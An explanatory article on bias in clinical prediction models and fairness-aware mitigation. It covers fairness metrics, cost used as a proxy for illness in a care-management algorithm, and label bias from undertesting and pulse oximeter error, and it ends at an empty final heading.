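# Bias in fairness-aware clinical algorithms, and whether mitigation can remove it

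## What fairness-aware clinical algorithms are and how their fairness is measured

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's records to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some later outcome. These models range from points scores that a doctor can add up by hand to neural networks that take X-ray images as input. Doctors use them to decide whom to scan, operate on or offer extra care, and most American hospitals now use at least a few. Developers fit the models to records of past care. If some patients were served worse than others because of race, sex, income or place, the records reflect this, and a model fitted to them can repeat the pattern. A fairness-aware algorithm is a model that developers have built or adjusted to meet a stated criterion of fairness across patient groups, such as catching the same share of ill patients among women as among men.

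Whether such an adjustment removes bias depends on what "bias" and "remove" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses. These senses are easier to tell apart once the reader understands how a model works.

### From records to a decision

ADNEX, a model for women due to have surgery for an ovarian tumour, is the running example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Its developers started with data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. They chose a target, the quantity a model is trained to predict, which for ADNEX is whether the tumour is malignant. Each patient in the data then needs a label, which is the recorded value of the target for that patient. Training searches for the rule that predicts the labels from the other recorded facts with the least error. Standard training, which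 statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all patients and has no term for fairness, so a group with few patients has little influence on the rule.

The finished model gives every new patient a score, a probability between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose the threshold at which that score leads to a particular action, and this choice, made outside the model, determines much of the algorithm's effect on patients. For ADNEX, experts often recommend advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more and a more conservative operation below that. Van Calster and colleagues explain the 10% threshold as a judgement about harm, since a surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave possible thresholds ranging from 5%, which means nineteen needless operations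 for each needed one, to 40%, which means three for every two.

Unequal treatment can enter at any of these steps. The target may be a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for another. For example, an American care programme ranked patients by predicted cost instead of illness. The labels may be wrong more often, or in a different way, for one group, which is called label bias. A single threshold may suit one group's circumstances better than another's.

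### Measuring errors and risks

Once a threshold is set, the model flags some patients and not others. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators (all ill patients for sensitivity, all flagged patients for predictive value), and one can change without the other.

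Missed cases and false alarms also cause different harms. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes these harms for a diabetes model. A person whose case is missed gets no preventive care. A false alarm wastes tests, and repeated false alarms lead clinicians to ignore correct alerts.

Calibration is a property of the score, not the flag. If a model gives a hundred people a risk of 20%, about twenty of them should have the outcome. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients, which researchers measure with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a later test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not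 change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then receive advice against advanced surgery.

Such a failure can also affect only one group. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a tool for predicting type 2 diabetes, underestimated risk in Black Americans and overestimated it in White Americans. A clinic that offered preventive care only to patients above a fixed score would have missed some Black patients whose actual risk was high enough to qualify.

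### The fairness criteria

Most fairness definitions in this field compare one of these quantities across groups. G is a patient's group, Y is the label (1 if ill, 0 if healthy), S is the score, and D is the flag (1 if the model flags the patient).

Demographic parity requires the same share of flagged patients in every group, regardless of the labels, so P(D = 1 | G = a) must be the same for every group a. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a decision-maker could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages matched. They also objected that a perfect predictor violates it whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, so an accurate model will flag a larger share of women than of men. Liu, Ning and colleagues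 (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 papers, of which 435 used some group criterion, and 134 of those compared rates of positive predictions. Given these counts, the conclusion in *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) that health researchers seldom use criteria of this type seems too strong.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) to be the same in every group for both y = 1 and y = 0, so all groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Their looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1, so sensitivity must match but false positive rates may differ. They had lending in mind, where people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. In a clinic, patients who are ill should have an equal chance of being identified.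 Gao and colleagues base the choice between the two on the harm that errors cause. Equal opportunity suits software that screens chest X-rays, where a missed finding delays treatment. Equalized odds suits rapid Covid-19 screening in an emergency department, where a miss leaves a patient without proper monitoring and a false alarm leads to unnecessary testing.

Calibration by group requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s for every score s and every group a, so a predicted risk of 20% must correspond to a 20% chance of the outcome in every group. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on criteria of this kind for clinical risk models. Such work is uncommon, since only 14 of the papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed considered calibration. This neglect is odd in medicine, where guidelines often tie treatment to a fixed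 risk, such as 7.5% or 20% for heart disease. If a score is not calibrated by group, the same cut-off can represent different actual risks in different groups.

Researchers have not agreed on any of these definitions. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) collected 63 fairness metrics, of which only 19 were designed for health care. They advise against using equalized odds, a popular metric, as a single summary number because there is no agreed way to combine its two rates. They prefer to report the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate side by side, but advise caution even then because both depend on the threshold.

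### A worked example

Suppose a disease is three times as common in group A as in group B, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. A test that responds to the disease the same way in everyone would behave like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 90 |
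| All flagged | 310 | 170 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 77% | 47% |

The model meets equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity because it flags 31% of group A but only 17% of group B. Raising group B's rate to 31% would mean flagging 310 people in a group where only 100 are ill, so at least 210 of those flagged would be healthy.

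A flag from the model also means a different level of risk in each group. Suppose the model reports just two scores, one for flagged and one for unflagged patients, and its developers set them from the pooled data. Of the 480 flagged patients, 320 are ill, so the score for a flag is 67%. That is too low for group A, where 77% of flagged patients are ill, and far too high for group B, where 47% are. Unflagged patients would get a score of about 5%, although 9% of them are ill in group A and 2% in group B. Calibration by group therefore fails at both scores. Better tuning cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once, because they conflict whenever one group has more illness than another, except under very restrictive conditions.

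How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged patients. Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that fairness concerns apply specifically to "polar" decisions, where nearly everyone would prefer to be on the same side of the line. An example is deciding who gets a place in a programme that could help every applicant but has too few places. If a flag means such a place, people in group B may ask why their group gets 170 places and group A gets 310. If it means a biopsy, they have a different grievance, because more than half of the flagged patients in B undergo the procedure without having the disease, compared with fewer than a quarter in A.

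In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) applied a lung cancer risk tool to data from a large American screening trial, using the recommended threshold of 2%. The tool placed 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants above this threshold. Among participants who had lung cancer, it missed 10% of Black, 13% of White, 44% of Hispanic and 28% of Asian patients. Using the same threshold for everyone therefore failed both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Coots and colleagues attribute the unequal screening rates mainly to differences between the groups' risk distributions.

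### Model error, and bias that a perfect fit would reproduce

A gap of this kind has at least two possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is unequal model error, where the model fits one group's records worse than another's. For example, dermatology models trained mainly on images of white skin do badly on more diverse patients, and adding images of darker skin should help. This is bias in the model, and in principle better data and better fitting can reduce it.

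The other is bias that a model would reproduce even if it fitted its data perfectly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) divides this bias into statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or inaccurate measurements. Societal bias refers to objectionable social conditions that even representative and accurate data record.

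The MELD score, which helps decide who receives a liver transplant, is an example of mismeasurement. It relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that is typically lower in women, but it applies one reference standard to both sexes. As Liu and colleagues explain, the score tends to understate women's kidney trouble and so lowers their chance of a transplant. Lung cancer is closer to the societal case. Black men in the United States have the highest rates of the disease of any group of men, which researchers attribute to factors such as exposure to carcinogens and access to care. The injustice lies in the conditions that produced the cancers. A model that predicts those rates correctly makes no error, and clinicians need its predictions to offer screening to the right people.

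The distinction matters for measurement because sensitivity, false positive rates and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. If group B in the worked example really has 200 ill patients but doctors diagnosed only half of them, the records show 100 ill patients and a sensitivity of 80%, so the model still passes equalized odds. If the model flags the undiagnosed patients at the same 10% rate as everyone else labelled healthy, it catches ten of them. Its real sensitivity is then 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the shortfall can't be detected from the recorded data.

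Matos and colleagues collected 63 metrics, 48 of which compare performance against labels in this way. They consider such metrics justified where the labels represent the population fairly, and prefer metrics that ignore labels, such as demographic parity, where the labels may encode unequal access to care. A metric that ignores labels can reveal a gap that faulty labels hide, but it cannot show whether the gap reflects a real difference in how common the disease is.

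A gap in performance between groups does not prove that a model is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed the theoretically best model, which returns each patient's true probability given the available data. They worked through six patterns of difference between groups, such as risk factors being more common in one group or the same disease presenting differently. With access to group membership, the ideal model had equal calibration across groups in all six patterns, but equal error rates were not guaranteed in any of them. A hospital that finds unequal sensitivity therefore has reason to investigate, but it needs to know something about how the data arose before it can name the cause.

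### Before, during and after training

Developers can try to reduce a disparity at three stages. Before training, they change the data, for example by giving more weight to patients from a group with few records. During training, they change how the model learns, usually by adding a penalty for unequal results or by filtering out group information. After training, they adjust the model's scores or thresholds for each group.

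In 267 of the 467 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, researchers tried to mitigate bias; in the other 200, they only looked for it. Of the 267 papers, 176 (66%) used methods that work during training, 96 (36%) used methods that change the data, and 31 (12%) used adjustments after training. The shares add up to more than 100% because 30 papers used more than one type. The most common techniques were fairness constraints during training (73 of 176 papers), some form of rebalancing for the data (82 of 96), and separate thresholds after training (19 of 31). These counts cover published research, so they are little guide to which methods hospitals use and no guide to which methods work.

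### What "remove" can mean

When developers report that they have removed bias, they may mean that they closed a gap between groups in recorded data. Hardt and colleagues claim only that their method adjusts a predictor to "remove discrimination according to our definition". That definition requires certain error rates to be equal across groups, measured against recorded labels at a given threshold. Whether a predictor meets it can be checked exactly and easily, but the result is only as reliable as the labels.

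They may instead mean that they erased information from the model. Before a neural network produces a score, it turns a patient's data into a list of internal numbers called a representation. To test whether the representation encodes race, developers have a second program try to predict the patient's race from those numbers, and they count the information as gone if the program does no better than guessing. Only seven papers in the review by Liu and colleagues measured removal of this kind. Erasing information is a separate goal from producing equal results. The model in the worked example could have no information about who belongs to A or B and still flag 31% of one group and 17% of the other.

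Patients and the public are more likely to have a third thing in mind, the end of a disparity in care. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) defines algorithmic bias as a difference in a model's results or performance that may lead to unequal allocation or outcomes, and disparity as a difference in the quality of health care. Pfohl and colleagues likewise hold that fairness is a property of the effect a model has on outcomes where people use it, not of the model itself.

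Evidence on that effect is scarce. All the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used retrospective data, which can show that a gap in the records has closed but seldom that anyone received better treatment as a result. Patients whom the model flags may still go untreated. Suppose that in the worked example 90% of flagged patients in group A get the follow-up they need, but only 60% in group B do, because they live further from the clinic or have worse insurance. Then 216 of the 300 ill patients in A (72%) get care, compared with 48 of the 100 in B (48%), although the model's sensitivity is 80% in both groups.

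## When the predicted outcome stands in for illness

Hospital records don't measure illness directly, so a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may buy a model that predicts a related outcome, such as next year's medical bills. If equally ill people run up different bills depending on their group, the model has target choice bias. Its labels measure the wrong thing, even if the records give everyone's bills correctly. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call this "label choice bias" and describe it as a mismatch between the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, and the actual target, which is the variable the model predicts.

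Label error is a different problem from a badly chosen proxy. A missed diagnosis of heart failure is a wrong label for the right target, and a better test would correct it. An insurer's record of what it paid for a patient's care is already accurate, but it doesn't measure how ill the patient is. The terms are used loosely, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, for example, uses "label bias" for a badly chosen proxy. Some cases also fit both descriptions, since a billing code for heart failure can record a transaction accurately while being unreliable evidence of the disease. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Correcting label error requires finding the missed diagnoses, whereas a developer who has trained on cost may have a better variable in the same database.

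### The care programme

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that ranked American patients by predicted cost. Health systems use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are few because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

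Researchers outside a company seldom see how its algorithm works, but in this case they had the inputs, the scores, the target and data on the patients' later health. Their main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its developers had left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

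At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients and HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that a blood pressure difference of this size implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the HbA1c difference a 30% difference.

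To estimate how the gap affected who got places on the programme, they simulated a different selection. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

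That second figure is often quoted, but it is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a good algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used conditions recorded in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know in advance. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so sick White patients below the cutoff stayed there.

### Calibrated for cost, biased for health

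The algorithm worked by the manufacturer's own standard. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

The relation between cost and health differed by race. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, as well as Black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of them. Average total costs conceal the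 gap because Black patients were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions each against 1.2, and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

Simple algebra shows why good calibration for cost produced the bias. Let C be a patient's cost and H the number of chronic conditions, and suppose for simplicity that spending per condition is a fixed amount k within each group, so that C = k × H. If the score is calibrated for cost, patients with a score of s have an average cost of s in every group, so they have an average of s / k conditions. At the same score, patients in a group with a smaller k are therefore sicker.

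Suppose an algorithm predicts costs perfectly, and spending per condition is $2,000 in group A and $1,600 in group B. A patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 then has four conditions in group A but five in group B. More accurate cost predictions would not remove this difference.

### What a fairness criterion would have certified

Now suppose the developers of this imaginary model want to prove that it is fair. They set the threshold for extra care at $8,000 and give the label 1 to every patient whose costs reach that amount. Because the model predicts costs perfectly, it flags all of these patients and only them. Sensitivity is 100% and the false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so the model meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its scores are also calibrated in each group.

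A patient in group A with four conditions costs $8,000 and gets a place. A patient in group B with the same four conditions costs $6,400 and does not. If the developers had added a penalty for unequal error rates during training, it would have been zero from the start and had no effect. The penalty might change a less accurate model, but it would only bring the groups' error rates in predicting cost closer together, and that gives no reason to expect sicker patients to move up the list. A model can therefore satisfy a fairness constraint measured against cost and still under-serve the sicker group.

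In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a model can be accurate, reproducible and formally fair and still rest on a poor target. They want ethics committees and journals to ask whether the target is adequate before anyone compares groups.

If the developers had chosen demographic parity as their criterion instead, they would have made things worse, even though it does not use the labels and Matos and colleagues prefer it for this kind of programme.

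Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, counted in patient-years, but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The cut-off selected 3% of the whole sample, or about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Demographic parity would require selecting 3% of each group. Black patients would have lost about a third of their places, and their share would have fallen from 17.7% to 11.9%, although they were already sicker than White patients with the same scores. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and the figures from this programme support this.

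A parity test could base each group's expected share of selections on how much illness the group has, or compare selection rates only among equally ill patients. Either version would have exposed the problem, but both require a measure of illness, and a developer who has one can train the model on it.

### Retraining on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues did this with their own data. They trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in their target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table gives the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

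| Target used in training | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly by the usual measures, and a buyer could defend choosing any of them. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs reduced the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points but nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% under the researchers' own cost model. That share was already 17.7% under the commercial algorithm, so the improvement over the product in use is smaller.

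Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band, at the hospital's actual rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. Human review is a common safeguard, but these doctors saw only patients the score had already sorted, and other administrative rules limited who could enrol.

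The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

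This is one of the largest reported reductions from a single change to a clinical algorithm, and it needed no fairness term in the training. About a sixth of the gap remained, perhaps partly because the new index still included cost. The count of conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness because, as Obermeyer and colleagues concede in the playbook, patients have to visit a clinic to receive a diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the true excess was larger than 7,758. The 84% refers to a gap in recorded data. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still planning to put the improvements into a later version, so nobody had yet measured whether more of the sicker patients got a nurse or an appointment.

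### Finding a bad target before it does harm

Target choice bias is hard to spot because a model with it can pass the ordinary tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider it harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The playbook goes further and says that no basic check will reveal it, so someone has to state the ideal target and then measure the algorithm against it.

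For the care programme, this means plotting patients' health against their scores, separately for each group, and repeating the plot with several measures of health because all of them have some bias. Emergency triage needs more preparation. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. At one medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then searched the records for them. The index identified these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

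In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical shortcut called AEquity, which needs only a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. The researchers train it on increasing numbers of patients from one group and record how quickly the reconstruction error falls. They use that curve to calculate AEq, the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size. A higher AEq means the group's data are harder to learn. If a predicted outcome selects similar patients in two groups, the groups' AEq values should be close.

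They tested this on the care programme's three targets with 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients rated high-risk by predicted total cost, the two groups' AEq values differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. With chronic conditions as the target, the difference was not significant (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly with all three targets, but least with chronic conditions.

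AEquity ranked the targets in the same order as the 2019 study, using about 3% of the data. This was a modest test because the biased target was already known. The records were probably synthetic, since Gulamali and colleagues used only public data and the 2019 team could release only a synthetic version of theirs. The method's logic also has a gap, because two groups can be equally easy to learn while one is sicker, and a good target can produce different values if a disease takes different forms in the two groups.

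In a second example from the same study, which used a national health survey, the groups' values differed by 1.00 when the target was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five. The researchers chose five years as the less biased target. But a clinic deciding who needs urgent help still has reason to care about the coming year, whatever the similarity scores are. AEquity seems most useful as a warning that a target needs scrutiny. It cannot supply a better target, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is systematically distorted, new gold-standard labels are needed, which take money and clinical expertise to produce.

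In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the 2019 study. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist urges health system leaders to audit tools before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. For target choice bias, an important thing for vendors to disclose is what the tool predicts. The playbook describes an imaginary auditor who asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts. The team answers that it predicts risk, and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost.

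## Missed diagnoses and unequal testing in the training labels

A hospital that switches from predicting cost to predicting a diagnosis still depends on doctors having made that diagnosis. If they recognise heart failure less often in one group, the records contain label bias even though the model has the right target. Let Z be 1 if a patient is actually ill and 0 if not, and let Y, as before, be the label. Label errors that are equally common in all groups lower a model's accuracy for everyone. With label bias, the chance that Y differs from Z depends on the patient's group, and a model that fits Y closely reproduces those errors as well as detecting the disease.

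Label bias in medicine often arises because doctors did not test a patient or because the test works less well on some patients than on others.

### Patients whom nobody tested

A hospital finds out whether a patient has a blood infection only if a doctor orders a culture. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that a clinical model can itself influence who gets the follow-up test, and so which labels are available to evaluate it.

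Untested patients have no test result to use as a label. Many developers record them as healthy, according to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022). One reason to include these patients is that a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. Sepsis models often use this labeling because their labels come from laboratory results. If the test is accurate, the label is Y = T × Z, where T is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one, and Z is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also uses this formula. An ill patient who was not tested is therefore labeled 0.

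Chang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unequal testing. In disparate censorship, doctors test one group at a lower rate overall. In undertesting, they test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting can occur even when overall testing rates are equal. If a disease is twice as common in group B as in group A and doctors test 30% of each, they are probably testing B's patients less often than equally sick patients in A.

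Chang and colleagues compared testing in 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital that researchers often use to train clinical models. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a common test for heart failure. This establishes disparate censorship, but not that Black patients were undertested, because the two groups may have come to hospital with different problems.

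Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made a closer comparison at two American teaching hospitals. They matched each Black emergency patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. However, Obermeyer's team found that a widely used triage index picked up serious conditions less often in Black patients. If the triage score understates how ill Black patients are, the matched White patients will be less ill than the Black patients, and the comparison will understate any undertesting.

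Unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for one group. Chang and colleagues proved that if two groups have the same recorded characteristics, and these predict disease equally well in both, the model cannot distinguish the groups and ranks patients equally well in each. If one group has more risk factors, the effect depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations, severe undertesting of the lower-risk group produced an AUROC gap of at most 0.01, while undertesting of the higher-risk group produced a gap that grew with the number of missed cases. A gap can also appear when the same symptoms indicate different risks in the two groups. For example, heart attacks may present differently in women.

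These results cover only ranking. A model can rank patients in an undertested group correctly and still underestimate all their risks, which matters in any clinic that treats patients above a fixed risk threshold. Chang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which doctors order fewer tests for patients with low scores, and those untested patients are then labeled "healthy" in new training data.

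Statisticians can sometimes correct for selective labels by giving tested patients more weight. If doctors test a quarter of the patients of a certain type, each tested patient of that type counts four times. Ulichney and Coston combine such weights with predictions of the model's error to estimate how a model will perform in a new hospital. Their method works only if every type of patient has some chance of being tested, which the data can partly confirm. Doctors must also choose whom to test using only facts in the record, and no analysis of the record can confirm that they did. For example, this condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and nobody records it.

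### When the instrument reads differently

Equal testing does not help if the test is less accurate in one group. A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that the blood absorbs. Skin pigment probably alters the relation between light and oxygen, so the device can show a normal reading when a patient with dark skin has low oxygen. An arterial blood sample is more reliable but more invasive. If the sample shows an oxygen saturation below 88% while the oximeter reading is normal, doctors call the condition occult hypoxemia.

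*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study that found occult hypoxemia in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96%. A Black patient with a reading of 92% might therefore be sent home when a correct reading would have led to admission. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 patients and found the same problem in children, with occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

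Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve this. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of about 151,000 surgical patients in which the oximeter read 0.2 points too low on average for White patients and 0.6 points too high for Black patients, with standard deviations of the error of 6.3 and 9.1 points respectively. A correction of 0.8 points would equalise the averages but leave the wider scatter. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from American veterans' hospitals, found a practical consequence of this scatter. When an oximeter had recently agreed with a blood sample, doctors could place some trust in a White patient's later normal reading, but less in a Black patient's.

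If a developer trains a model to predict low oxygen using labels from oximeters, the data will record patients with occult hypoxemia as healthy, and these patients are disproportionately Black. Comparing testing rates would not reveal the problem because every patient has an oximeter reading. The evidence on oximeters also has a selective-labels problem. Researchers can compare oximeter readings with arterial measurements only in patients whose doctors took an arterial sample, and in MIMIC-IV Black patients were less likely to have one.

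It is less clear how much the error harms patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with occult hypoxemia fairly consistently do worse than those without it, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial disparities in these effects. In a non-binding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration proposes that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and measure their skin tone both by eye, against a colour scale, and by instrument. Better devices would improve future labels but could not correct the readings already in hospital databases.

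### Fifty missing diagnoses

The effect of label bias on a fairness audit depends on which patients the labels miss. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Group A's records are correct. In group B, doctors missed 50 of the 200, so the records show 150 ill patients and 850 healthy ones. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the recorded cases and 10% of the truly healthy patients. The table compares two scenarios. In the first, the 50 missed patients resemble B's other ill patients, and the model flags 40 of them. In the second, their disease looks different, and the model flags only 10.

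| | Group A | Group B, misses at random | Group B, missed patients look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Recorded as ill and flagged | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Ill, recorded as healthy and flagged | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Sensitivity in the audit | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate in the audit | 10% | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 65% |
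| True false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the doctors' misses are random, the model treats the groups equally but still fails the audit. The 40 ill patients whom the model caught and the doctors missed are counted as false alarms, so the false positive rate in B appears to be 120 out of 850, or 14.1%. A developer who enforces equalized odds by bringing B down to 10% has to withdraw 35 of those 120 flags. If the 35 are spread evenly across the 120, about 12 of them belong to patients who are ill, so the constraint penalises the model for detecting illness that the doctors missed.

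Missed diagnoses also distort calibration. The records miss a quarter of group B's ill patients at random, so among B patients whose true risk is 20%, only 15% have a recorded diagnosis, and a correct score of 20% looks too high. Recalibrating the model on these records would cut every predicted risk in group B by a quarter and move some patients below the threshold for treatment.

If the missed patients look different from the diagnosed ones, the audit errs in the opposite direction. It shows equal sensitivity and false positive rates of 10% and 10.6%, a difference few reviewers would question. But the model finds only 130 of B's 200 ill patients, because it misses the same patients the doctors missed. This case seems more worrying for clinical data, since doctors are most likely to miss atypical patients, and a model trained on their diagnoses learns to recognize typical ones.

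An auditor who suspects 50 missed cases but doesn't know which patients they are can still calculate the range of possible sensitivities. The model's true sensitivity in B is 60% (120 of 200) if it flagged none of them and 85% (170 of 200) if it flagged them all. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a formal version of this analysis for criminal justice, where a record of arrest stands in for an offence. On two real datasets, even small biases in the labels put an audit's conclusions in doubt. Hospitals could do the same analysis with plausible rates of missed diagnosis, and a range of 60% to 85% would be more informative than a single figure of 80%.

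### When a constraint can recover the best model

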